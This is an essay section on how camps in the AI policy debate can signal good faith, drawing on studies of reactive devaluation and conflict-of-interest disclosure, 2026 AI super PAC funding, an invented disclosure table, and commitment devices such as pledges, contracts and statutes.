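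### Why opponents misread good offers

People tend to misjudge what drives the other side. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why parties engage in conflict. Each rated either their own party's motives or the opposing party's on a scale from 1 to 7. Those rating their own party gave it 4.47 for love of its members and 3.63 for hate of its opponents, while those rating the opposing party gave it 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate. Surveys of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians found the same pattern, although Palestinians rated their own side's hate almost as high as its love.

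In another survey of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence to hate were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was −0.23, so this belief accounted for only about 5% of the variation in willingness. A survey also can't show which attitude came first.

Waytz and colleagues then tried to correct the bias by paying for accuracy. Of 331 Democrats and Republicans, those in the control group rated the opposing party 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. Those offered money for an accurate answer rated it 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love, reversing the pattern. They were also slightly more optimistic about reaching an agreement, but not significantly more willing to negotiate. Some may have guessed that the researchers would pay for the kinder answer.

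People in the AI dispute mostly accuse each other of greed or a desire for control, rather than attributing actions to love or hate. But each camp could easily make the same kind of mistake, explaining its own lobbying by concern for the public and the other side's by money. An advocate can borrow the idea of paying for accuracy by writing down an opponent's main objection before they meet and betting a colleague that the prediction is right. Losing a few of these bets is a cheap way to learn how poorly one understands the other side.

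People also think less of a proposal when an opponent makes it, a tendency the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger named reactive devaluation in 1988. In an early experiment, researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in U.S. and Soviet nuclear weapons. The share who thought the plan was even-handed or favored the United States was 90% when researchers attributed it to Ronald Reagan, 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, described a related effect, in which people rate a proposal lower after the other party has offered it than before.

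Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the idea on real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated a plan their own government had written less favorably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks also thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for Israelis and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. A moderate in the safety camp or the open-model camp may therefore face suspicion from hardliners on both sides.

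Some of this discounting is reasonable. If an opponent likes a proposal whose effects are hard to judge, that is evidence that it benefits the opponent. Someone who distrusts chip-makers is right to read a bill on open models more carefully if Nvidia drafted it. But it is a mistake to keep discounting a proposal when its terms are plain.

The effect doesn't always appear. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, asked 450 Israelis whether they would vote for the Geneva Accords, a peace plan that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated. Participants first heard imaginary poll results for each population. Palestinian support made no detectable difference, as 48% would vote for the plan when most Palestinians favored it and 52% when most opposed it. Support among other Israelis mattered much more, raising the share from 39%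 when most opposed the plan to 57% when most favored it.

Participants were also more willing to vote for the plan when the two populations felt the same way about it (55% versus 46%), apparently because they expected a balanced deal to last. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli concession more highly after reading that the Palestinians had rejected it than after reading that they had accepted it. Joint authorship may have protected the Geneva plan, or participants may not have taken the imaginary polls very seriously.

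These results suggest that advocates should avoid presenting a finished offer under their own name, and should instead draft it with opponents or ask someone their opponents trust to assess it publicly. For example, a safety group that wants open-model developers to accept testing should first try to persuade one respected open-model developer. The group should be open about its own part. Secretly writing a bill for a friendly neutral group to propose would avoid reactive devaluation, but it would also be bad faith, and a leak would confirm opponents' suspicions.

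### Asking opponents

The simplest way to learn what opponents suspect is to interview them, but people often go into such meetings hoping to explain rather than learn. *Relational Barriers* (Bland and Ross, 2008), which draws lessons from peace work in Northern Ireland and between Israelis and Palestinians, describes naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are and that the other side's view is distorted by bias. Both sides then expect the other to become more reasonable once it hears the facts, and both leave disappointed. These are practitioners' reflections, not experimental results, but they suggest that the advocate should spend the first meeting asking questions, without defending the bill at all.

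A safety group might interview ten critics of its bill separately, including some with no professional role in the debate. It could ask each of them what they think the group really wants, who controls it, and what the law will look like five years after it passes. An open-model group could ask supporters of the bill similar questions, as well as what they think the group would do if a published model turned out to be dangerous.

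The interviewer then writes out the critic's case in a paragraph, sends it to the critic, and revises it until the critic accepts the wording. A first attempt might read, "You think this bill bans open models." The critic might change it to, "I think this bill exempts my model today, but lets an agency remove the exemption without a vote." Reassurance about the bill's present text would address the first version, but the second calls for a change to the agency's powers, which the group might never have considered.

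Once the wording is settled, the interviewer asks, "What could we do that you wouldn't expect from us if you were right about us?" This question puts the separating condition in plain language, and letting the critic propose the act should reduce reactive devaluation. The critic should also say how far the act would change their view, and both sides should keep a dated note of the answer. The group should then answer the same question about the critic.

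Bland and Ross also suggest asking whether each side can describe a future that the other would find bearable. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who refused any deal that preserved apartheid's power structure but spoke constantly about the place of white South Africans in the country he wanted. A safety advocate could likewise describe what a university group could still publish under the proposed law. An open-model advocate could describe how the country would respond to a published model that made it much easier to build a biological weapon. If an advocate can't describe such a future, the opponent's fear may be justified.

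### Doubts about AI and doubts about the advocate

Some objections raised in interviews will be about AI itself, not the advocate's honesty. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the chain of premises behind each. The models labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains and had no reservations about 196.

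The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and found that 7,526 of 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. They looked in each pair for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled every other point. On average, 40.1% of these concerned causes, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts and 11.1% values. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently. The two disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

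A months-long forecasting exercise with skeptics and concerned experts had similar results. If both findings are right, evidence could in principle settle much of the argument about severe risk. An advocate facing doubts about causes or forecasts should offer to test them jointly with the skeptic, because disclosing donors won't resolve those doubts.

Koçak and colleagues, however, analyzed interviews with podcast guests, not lobbyists. They also compared views about AI's risks rather than about what the law should do, where values such as distrust of government may matter more. None of their five labels directly captures the belief that the other side is lying, so their results help explain why people disagree about AI but not why they don't believe each other.

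They also found that in 76% of cases the argument depended on at least one premise the speaker had left unstated, most often a value. The written restatement should therefore include the critic's unspoken assumptions, so that the critic can correct them.

### Telling skeptics from opponents who can't afford to be convinced

Some opponents would lose their jobs, donors or standing if they changed their minds. Bland and Ross warn against trying to convince people of "what they can't afford to understand". They add that a militant may turn to politics after only a slight shift in the odds, from 51% in favor of violence to 49%. So the advocate has to work out which critics are close to changing their minds and which would not change them whatever happened.

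Ties to industry are an obvious clue, but a poor one on their own. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Johnston collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism, a charitable movement with close links to AI safety, is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. The attacks were not new, but each spiked immediately after the resignation.

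Much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political operatives who work for them. But Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. An advocate who treated all these critics as paid would insult some who might have listened.

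Johnston writes in defense of safety advocates and analyzes only one platform. A bigger problem is that Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the results can't show what share of all skeptics have a financial stake. The spike doesn't prove coordination either, since Coxon's posts had drawn 173 million views and many people would have reacted to them without being coordinated. A critic of the safety camp could probably map its shared funders in the same way.

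A critic's behavior after the interview is better evidence. A persuadable skeptic can usually name something the advocate could do to change their view, and their view shifts at least a little when the advocate does it. An opponent who benefits from distrust tends either to name nothing or to raise a new objection whenever one is answered. One new objection proves little, because people often think of better arguments later. If it happens three or four times, the advocate should stop making concessions to that person. The same test applies to the advocate, who may also have donors who would dislike a change of mind.

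### When the real audience is someone else

Lobbyists have to fight a bill whatever they privately think of its backers, so their public reaction is a poor measure of whether a signal worked. If a lobbyist convinced of the backers' good faith would still attack the bill 95 times out of 100, and an unconvinced one would attack it every time, further attacks are almost no evidence that the signal failed, and offering more concessions to stop them is a waste.

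The same act may still persuade legislators, their staff and developers who haven't taken a side. Koçak and colleagues think their own method can likewise help onlookers understand a dispute even if the disputants never agree. An advocate whose real audience is onlookers should interview them too, because their doubts may differ from the opponent's. A legislator's aide may care less about who funds a safety group than about whether the bill's author will still defend it after a compromise. The aide also has little time, so a threshold in the bill's text or a signed agreement with a penalty will probably count for more than a long history of good conduct.

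Opponents are still useful because they have the strongest reason to find loopholes in an offer, and legislators can learn from the ones they find. An advocate can publish the offer, invite named opponents to criticize it, and fix the faults they identify. If the opponents refuse to say what would satisfy them, legislators can see that too. But an advocate who makes an offer only because opponents are sure to refuse it is acting in bad faith. Before publishing, the advocate should be ready to carry out the offer the next day if opponents accept.

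## Disclosing who pays and what is being lobbied for

The two AI camps' suspicions about each other's money are easier to check than their other suspicions, because donations and contracts leave records. An advocate can publish those records before an opponent finds them. But readers who learn of a financial tie usually trust the advocate less, so disclosure hurts honest advocates too. How much good faith disclosure signals depends on what advocates publish, how early they publish it and who checks it.

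### What election law already reveals

American election law requires super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, to name their donors. Anyone could therefore look up who paid for the two networks that fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

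Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The two totals may not count spending the same way, but they make it hard for safety advocates to claim that industry is far outspending them. In the biggest fight, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

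The filings leave gaps on both sides. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, and Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because if the nonprofit spends it on salaries and research, it can put more of its other donors' money into elections.

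### What to publish

An advocacy group should start by disclosing its donors, the amount each gave, and the share of its budget that came from each. The share shows how badly losing a donor would hurt the group. A gift of $500,000 is half of a $1 million budget but only 2.5% of a $20 million one. If the donor is a fund or a front group, the list should name the person or company that supplied the money. It should also include free computing and cloud credits, valued at their market price.

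Donors who give very little can stay anonymous. American states require campaigns to name donors above thresholds that range from $1 to $300, and *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (2013) presents evidence that this disclosure discourages people from making small contributions. A policy group can set its own threshold much higher, perhaps at $5,000, because a few hundred dollars is too little to buy a group's position. It should still publish the number and total of the smaller gifts, so readers can see whether a large donor might be hidden among them.

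Stock held by funders and staff can matter more than donations. Suppose a philanthropist gives a safety group $2.2 million a year and holds $300 million of stock in a closed AI lab. If the group's favorite bill raised the lab's value by 1%, the philanthropist would gain $3 million, more than the year's gift. The same reasoning applies to an open-model group whose funder owns shares in a chip-maker. Staff who left an AI company with stock should publish a range for its value and say which bills they don't work on because of it.

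Opponents also want to know what funders get for their money, so the group should publish its grant agreements, or at least the clauses on who can read drafts, ask for changes or block publication. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and ordinary Americans for *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. They found that trust in a paper fell by 52% if the company that supplied its data kept the right to review the results, and rose by 12% if the company had waived that right. A funder gives up a lot by waiving the right if it meant to interfere and nothing if it didn't, so a waiver comes close to meeting the separating condition.

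Epoch AI, a research group, released FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch acknowledged the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. In January 2025, people who had worked on the benchmark complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that its contract had barred it from revealing the tie earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. That may well be true, but outsiders had no document to check, and they learned of the promise only after the score was announced.

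Finally, the group should publish the text of any bill or amendment on the day officials receive it. Anthropic didn't do this with a federal AI bill it had been pitching to members of Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. The bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the bill would override some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

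The angriest critics came from Anthropic's own side of the debate. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, and would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company, long seen as the safety-minded lab, as on the defensive. Within days Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the text, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

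Anthropic defended the draft by saying it just put into legal language a policy framework the company had been promoting to lawmakers since June. Lobbyists of every kind share drafts privately while the wording is still changing, so the secrecy doesn't prove bad faith. But if the ideas were already public, the company risked little by posting the text too. Critics would have raised the same objections, but as comments on a public proposal, and nobody could have presented the draft as a hidden aim.

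### When to publish, in what form, and who checks

An advocate who delays disclosing a financial tie risks having an opponent reveal it first. Kevin Folta, a plant scientist at the University of Florida, publicly defended genetically modified crops and said he had no financial ties to Monsanto, which sold them. In 2015 an activist group, U.S. Right to Know, obtained his emails through public-records requests. The emails showed that Monsanto had given $25,000 to his science outreach program and that he had promised the company a solid return on its investment.

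The money paid for outreach, not for Folta's salary or laboratory, and nobody showed that it had changed a scientific result. U.S. Right to Know got most of its funding from the Organic Consumers Association, which campaigns against modified crops. These facts did not protect Folta, because the emails contradicted what he had said. If he had announced the gift when it arrived, his opponents would have had much less to reveal.

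An advocate should post a new gift within weeks, and in any case before next testifying or publishing on a subject that affects the donor. A short list works better than an explanation. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) describes an experiment in which 1,213 people watched an attack ad from a 2010 Senate race. A plain list of the top five donors and their gifts made the ad less effective, while a news article naming the top donors appeared to have no effect, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). The list belongs at the top of a report or witness statement, where a busy legislative aide will see it.

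Few people trust self-reporting. Only 2% of the economists whom Barrios and colleagues surveyed thought that academic economists disclose their conflicts properly. An outside accountant can compare a group's donor list with its bank records and tax filings, and with the grant lists that many foundations publish. The group should agree before the audit begins that the accountant will publish any errors. Skeptics will trust the audit more if they help choose the auditor.

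In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sought similar information by subpoenaing several nonprofits that had criticized its corporate restructuring. They included The Midas Project and Encode, a youth-led group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them, and both groups said he didn't fund them. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, objected that the company had also demanded the group's private messages about the California law. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this didn't seem great.

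An audited donor list would have answered the question about Musk without a court and left OpenAI with less excuse for its other demands, though it would not have protected the groups' private messages. Groups have a legitimate reason to keep their strategy and their correspondence with vulnerable members private, and they can say so while disclosing who funds them. An advocate who wants opponents to disclose something should publish the same thing first. OpenAI's subpoenas looked worse because its president was funding a super PAC that attacked supporters of regulation.

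### A model disclosure

The Lakeshore AI Policy Project, an invented safety group with 16 staff and an income of $4 million, might publish this statement for 2026.

| Item | What the group publishes |
|---|---|
| Largest donor | Alder Fund, $2.2 million, 55% of income. Its founder holds about $300 million of stock in a closed AI lab. |
| Other foundations | Two, both named, $800,000 in total, 20% of income. Neither holds stock in an AI company. |
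| Employees of AI companies | 38 people, all named with their employers, $600,000 in total, 15% of income. |
| Donors below $5,000 | 900 people, unnamed, $280,000 in total, 7% of income. |
| Speaking and training fees | Four named clients, $120,000 in total, 3% of income. |
| Staff stock | The policy director holds between $250,000 and $500,000 of stock in the same lab as Alder's founder, and does not work on bills about open models. |
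| Donor influence | Full grant agreements online. Alder sees reports when the public does. It asked for one change after publication, and the group refused. |
| Lobbying | $320,000, on three named bills. The group posted both of its draft amendments on the day it gave them to congressional staff. |
| Elections | No money to candidates or super PACs. Four staff members gave $9,400 in total from their own pockets. |
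| Audit | An outside accountant matched every gift of $5,000 or more to bank records, and found one of $12,000 that the group had left off its first list. |

The first line of the table is embarrassing, but the group should leave it at the top. At average cost, Alder's money pays for about 9 of the 16 staff, so a skeptic can reasonably doubt that Lakeshore would campaign for something Alder's founder hated. Reporting the missing $12,000 gift also helps, because an audit that reports a small error is easier to believe than one that never finds any.

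An open-model group could use the same table, with a chip-maker or venture fund in the top row and another row for free computing. Real disclosures rarely go this far. When Barrios and colleagues summarized their study for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, they listed their own ties at the end. Luigi Zingales named a financial startup he advises and a report he produced for the Inter-American Development Bank, and linked to a full statement. The list gives no amounts, although they had found that mentioning a $400,000 payment reduced readers' trust further.

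### What disclosure does to credibility

Barrios and colleagues questioned 1,500 ordinary Americans and two groups of academic economists. Participants read the main finding of an invented paper and rated how much they believed it. When they then learned that the author had a conflict of interest, such as a consulting fee, their reported trust fell by 28% on average. The researchers argue that the true penalty is larger because readers already suspect that some papers are conflicted. They estimate that readers value a conflicted paper at 61% of an otherwise identical paper without a conflict.

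A simplified calculation shows how the two figures fit together. Suppose an unconflicted paper is worth 1, a conflicted one is worth 0.61, and 39% of papers are conflicted, the share the researchers found in a leading economics journal. A reader who doesn't know whether a paper is conflicted should value it at the average, about 0.85. Learning that the author has a conflict lowers the value to 0.61, a drop of 28%.

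The exact percentages are uncertain. Participants answered in words, and the researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% drop and "seriously" less trust as a 50% drop. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others responded. The comparisons between kinds of conflict are more reliable. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by only 44%. So Folta's $25,000 could have reduced trust in him nearly as much as a far larger payment, even if he had declared it.

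The researchers infer that the bias comes more from motivated reasoning, in which honest people drift toward conclusions that suit them, than from sponsors simply buying results. If so, Anthropic's leaked draft addressed the wrong problem. It would have let labs pay the evaluators who test their models as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule stops a lab from buying a favorable result, but an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

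Honest disclosure therefore reduces an advocate's credibility, and a dishonest advocate can try to avoid that loss by hiding the tie. Suppose exposure would destroy the advocate's credibility completely. Disclosing loses 28% of it for certain, while hiding the tie loses all of it, but only if someone finds out. A purely selfish advocate would disclose only if the chance of exposure was above 28%, or higher still if exposure did less damage. The main argument for audits is that they raise the chance of exposure enough that hiding a tie is no longer in a selfish advocate's interest. By the same reasoning, an advocate who discloses a tie that nobody was likely to discover has given unusually good evidence of sincerity.

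*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found a similar penalty in political ads, as Dowling and Wichowsky's experiment did. Attack ads from unknown groups worked better than ads from candidates, but disclosing the groups' donors removed the advantage. Groups with many small donors did no better after disclosure than groups with a few large ones, so a grassroots donor list probably won't earn an advocacy group much extra credit.

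Dowling and Wichowsky also had some participants read a news article about the group keeping its donors secret. This hurt the ad more than the list of donors did. People often cite the result as proof that secrecy backfires, but the evidence is mixed. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) showed 2,020 people an attack ad by a fictional group. Ending the ad with a line saying that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors" did little to reduce its effectiveness. A line naming the top donors reduced it more, but the effect was too small to distinguish reliably from having no disclaimer.

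Secrecy probably hurts when somebody draws attention to it. In another experiment, participants chose between a job applicant who admitted to having failed a course and one who declined to answer. They picked the one who admitted the failure 89% of the time, PBS reported, although an F is the worst grade the other could have been hiding. The researchers had made the refusal obvious to participants, and organized opponents will make a group's refusal obvious to legislators.

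Voters respond to openness beyond what the law requires, at least in some elections. In *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, Wood (2022) asked 1,490 people to choose between imaginary candidates in a party primary. Candidates who discouraged support from anonymous donors were 6 percentage points more likely to win a participant's vote than candidates who had such support. Missing a filing deadline lowered a candidate's chances by 12 points, while publishing more than the law required raised them by only about 2. The effects held even when participants disagreed with a candidate's policies. In a separate experiment on governor's races and ballot measures, Thomas Robinson found that funding information rarely swayed voters, who relied on party and policy instead, according to Durham University's *Information about political funding unlikely to sway voters*.

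Wood's candidates belonged to the same party, so her participants had no party label to go by, which may explain the difference. Legislators who haven't yet picked a side on AI are in a similar position, so disclosure should influence them most.

### Why declaring an interest can distort the advice

Disclosing an interest can make people more likely to follow advice, even though they trust it less. Sunita Sah and her colleagues had a man offer ferry passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. Without a recommendation, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would earn a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. They felt awkward about implying that he was biased, and didn't want to cost him his bonus.

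A lobbyist who declares an interest in person may put a junior aide in the same position. In a similar experiment by the same team, 84% of participants followed bad advice when the adviser told them about the conflict in person, compared with 52% when they learned of it from someone else. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) recommends involving an outside party and giving people time to think. An advocate can send the disclosure through a committee clerk before the meeting, and leave the meeting without asking for a commitment. Using the aide's discomfort to win a vote would be bad faith, even if the disclosure was accurate.

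Disclosure can also bias the adviser. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* explains that some advisers exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and others feel that having been honest about the conflict entitles them to push harder. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found across several experiments that disclosure made advice less biased when advisers thought their profession put clients first, and more biased when they thought it put advisers first. An AI policy group could reduce the temptation to exaggerate or push harder by finalizing its estimates and draft before it writes the disclosure.

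Disclosure may do the most good by changing funding decisions. Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers who must declare a conflict of interest tend to avoid having one, according to Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014). Something like this happened with Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million in 2026, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, Curi reported. The staff could object only because they knew about the money. Publicity can also provoke more spending. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving to candidates because of Leading the Future's early fundraising.

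### Why Vermont's food labels are a different case

People who favor disclosure often point to Vermont, which began requiring labels on genetically modified food in July 2016. Food companies had warned that labels would frighten shoppers. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) compared attitudes in Vermont and the rest of the country before and after the law, and found that the labels reduced opposition to modified food by about 19%. One explanation is that people fear a risk less when they feel they can choose whether to take it.

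The labels told shoppers what was in the product, not who had paid the scientists or lobbyists who defended it. Folta's case suggests that news of such payments pushes opinion the other way. So the Vermont result gives an advocate no reason to expect a donor list to win people over. It's better evidence for publishing facts about AI models, such as whether a company has quietly switched a customer to a weaker one. The Vermont study also covered a single state, where a federal law displaced the labeling rule within weeks, and it measured the attitudes of shoppers, not the campaigners who had spent years fighting the crops.

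### What backing a candidate costs

A group that fully discloses its election spending may still lose trust because of that spending. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested what happened when people learned that the scientific journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Of the 4,260 American participants, half read about the endorsement and half read about the journal's new visual design.

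Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated Nature 0.85 standard deviations less well informed and 0.63 less impartial. When Zhang offered participants articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, about 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with 37% of those who hadn't. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell slightly. Biden supporters trusted Nature only a little more, and the endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

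The experiment couldn't show how long the damage lasts, and an AI lobbying group doesn't start with the reputation of a famous journal. The loss of trust was larger among Trump supporters who hadn't expected an endorsement, so a group already considered partisan would lose less trust. But a safety group that presents itself as a neutral source of technical advice is in roughly Nature's position. Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who advocated a policy lost little or no credibility, so supporting a bill appears much safer than supporting a candidate.

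Both AI networks try to limit the problem by running one arm for each party. Leading the Future had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans by October 2026. This may reassure legislators in both parties that neither network simply works for the other party. It won't reassure opponents of the candidates the networks back, and the attacks on Bores gave his allies a reason to think the industry responds to AI rules with money rather than argument. An organization that wants skeptics to trust its evidence should stay out of elections altogether. It should also publish its staff's larger personal donations, because opponents will look them up anyway.

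### When to refuse the money

Disclosure works best as a signal when advocates argue against their disclosed interest. In one of Sah's scenarios, a doctor advised against a test that would have earned the doctor a fee, and participants who learned about the fee trusted the doctor more, according to *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*. In the invented example, suppose Lakeshore campaigns for a law that makes closed labs pay for the harm their models cause. Alder's founder has $300 million in such a lab and would stand to lose money, so the first line of the table would help Lakeshore's case.

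The same line hurts Lakeshore if it campaigns for limits on open models that compete with the lab. Lakeshore may be entirely sincere, but a front group would take the same money and say the same things, so opponents can't tell the two apart from the disclosure. Lakeshore can either drop the campaign or refuse Alder's money. Using Alder's money only for other work and funding the campaign from other sources wouldn't help much, for the same reason that Anthropic's condition on its gift doesn't.

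Refusing a donor's money is expensive, so a group should work out the cost in advance. Suppose Lakeshore decides that no donor may supply more than a quarter of its income. If its other income stays at $1.8 million, it can take at most $600,000 from Alder, for a total of $2.4 million. Its budget would fall by 40%, and it would probably have to let about six people go. An industry front would be unlikely to accept that loss unless its donor could make up the difference through another fund, so the audit should check for such payments.

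Some groups would have to close if they refused the money, because the safety camp has one dominant funder that small groups can't easily replace. Such a group could ask for several years' funding in advance, with no conditions and no right of review, so that it would lose nothing by displeasing the donor until the grant ran out. The donor could also sell the stock. Both steps would reduce the donor's hold on the group, though neither is as convincing as refusing the money.

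Refusing money is a credible signal only if the refusal comes before anyone exposes the tie. After Folta's emails became public, the University of Florida gave Monsanto's $25,000 to a campus food pantry. By then, keeping the money would have been harder than giving it up, so giving it up didn't show what he or the university would have done if nobody had looked. Refusing money also leaves other interests in place. Barrios and colleagues found that disclosing an author's political ties reduced trust by 17%, even though nobody had paid the author, and an advocate with no donors may still have a career and friendships that depend on one side winning.

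## Making promises that can be enforced, and answering for a broken one

Refusing a donor's money shows that an advocate is free of that donor now, but not what the advocate will do in three years, when a rival has pulled ahead or a new government offers a better deal. Karpf predicts that AI companies will drop any inconvenient promise, and an advocate can answer him only with a promise that is hard to drop. Before relying on one, an opponent should find out who decides whether the advocate has broken it, who can change its terms, and what the advocate would lose by breaking it.

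### Who can undo a promise

Commitment devices, arrangements that penalize or prevent breaking a promise, differ most in who can cancel them. The table starts with the one its maker can cancel most easily.

| Device | Who can undo it | Who judges a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The promiser, at any time | The promiser, then public opinion | Reputation |
| Pledge with a money forfeit | The promiser, by paying | Whoever the terms name | The stated sum |
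| Promise held by an outside trustee | The trustee, or whoever can replace the trustee | The trustee | Whatever the trustee holds |
| Contract | Both parties together, or a legislature | A court or arbitrator | Damages or a court order |
| Protection written into a statute | A majority of legislators, or a regulator if the law allows it | The courts | Often nothing, sometimes compensation |

An opponent evaluating a public pledge should read its amendment clause first. If the promiser can revise the pledge without anyone else's consent, it does little more than describe the promiser's current plans.

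A forfeit has to be large enough to deter a breach. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking its word and expects an 80% chance that the judge will rule against it. Only a forfeit above $12.5 million would deter it, because 80% of $12.5 million is $10 million. The money should go to a cause that neither side favors, since opponents who stood to collect it would have a reason to allege breaches. Forfeits do hold some people to their word. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial in the Philippines that offered smokers a deposit account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't.

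A trustee holds something the promiser needs, such as a deposit, a block of votes or the right to approve a product's release. Opponents should ask who appoints the trustee, who can dismiss them, and whether the promiser needs the trustee's consent or only has to consult them. A promiser who only has to consult the trustee can go ahead over the trustee's objections.

A contract lets the other side sue if a promise is broken. In 2001 the developers of an entertainment district in Los Angeles signed one with a coalition of neighborhood groups. The developers promised local jobs and affordable housing, and the coalition agreed not to oppose the project. A closed AI lab could likewise sign a contract with an open-source foundation promising not to lobby for mandatory tests of models below a stated size for five years. Both parties should take legal advice first, because a court may hesitate to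 enforce limits on petitioning the government.

A statute can protect open-weight models by exempting those below a threshold, but an opponent has to check who can change it. The European Union's AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations. The European Commission can change that threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. A stronger clause would let the regulator raise the threshold but never lower it. But developers keep learning to build more capable models with less computing, so if a dangerous model appeared below the threshold, the public would have to wait for the legislature to act.

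### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels, with stronger protections against misuse and theft required at each higher level. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment".

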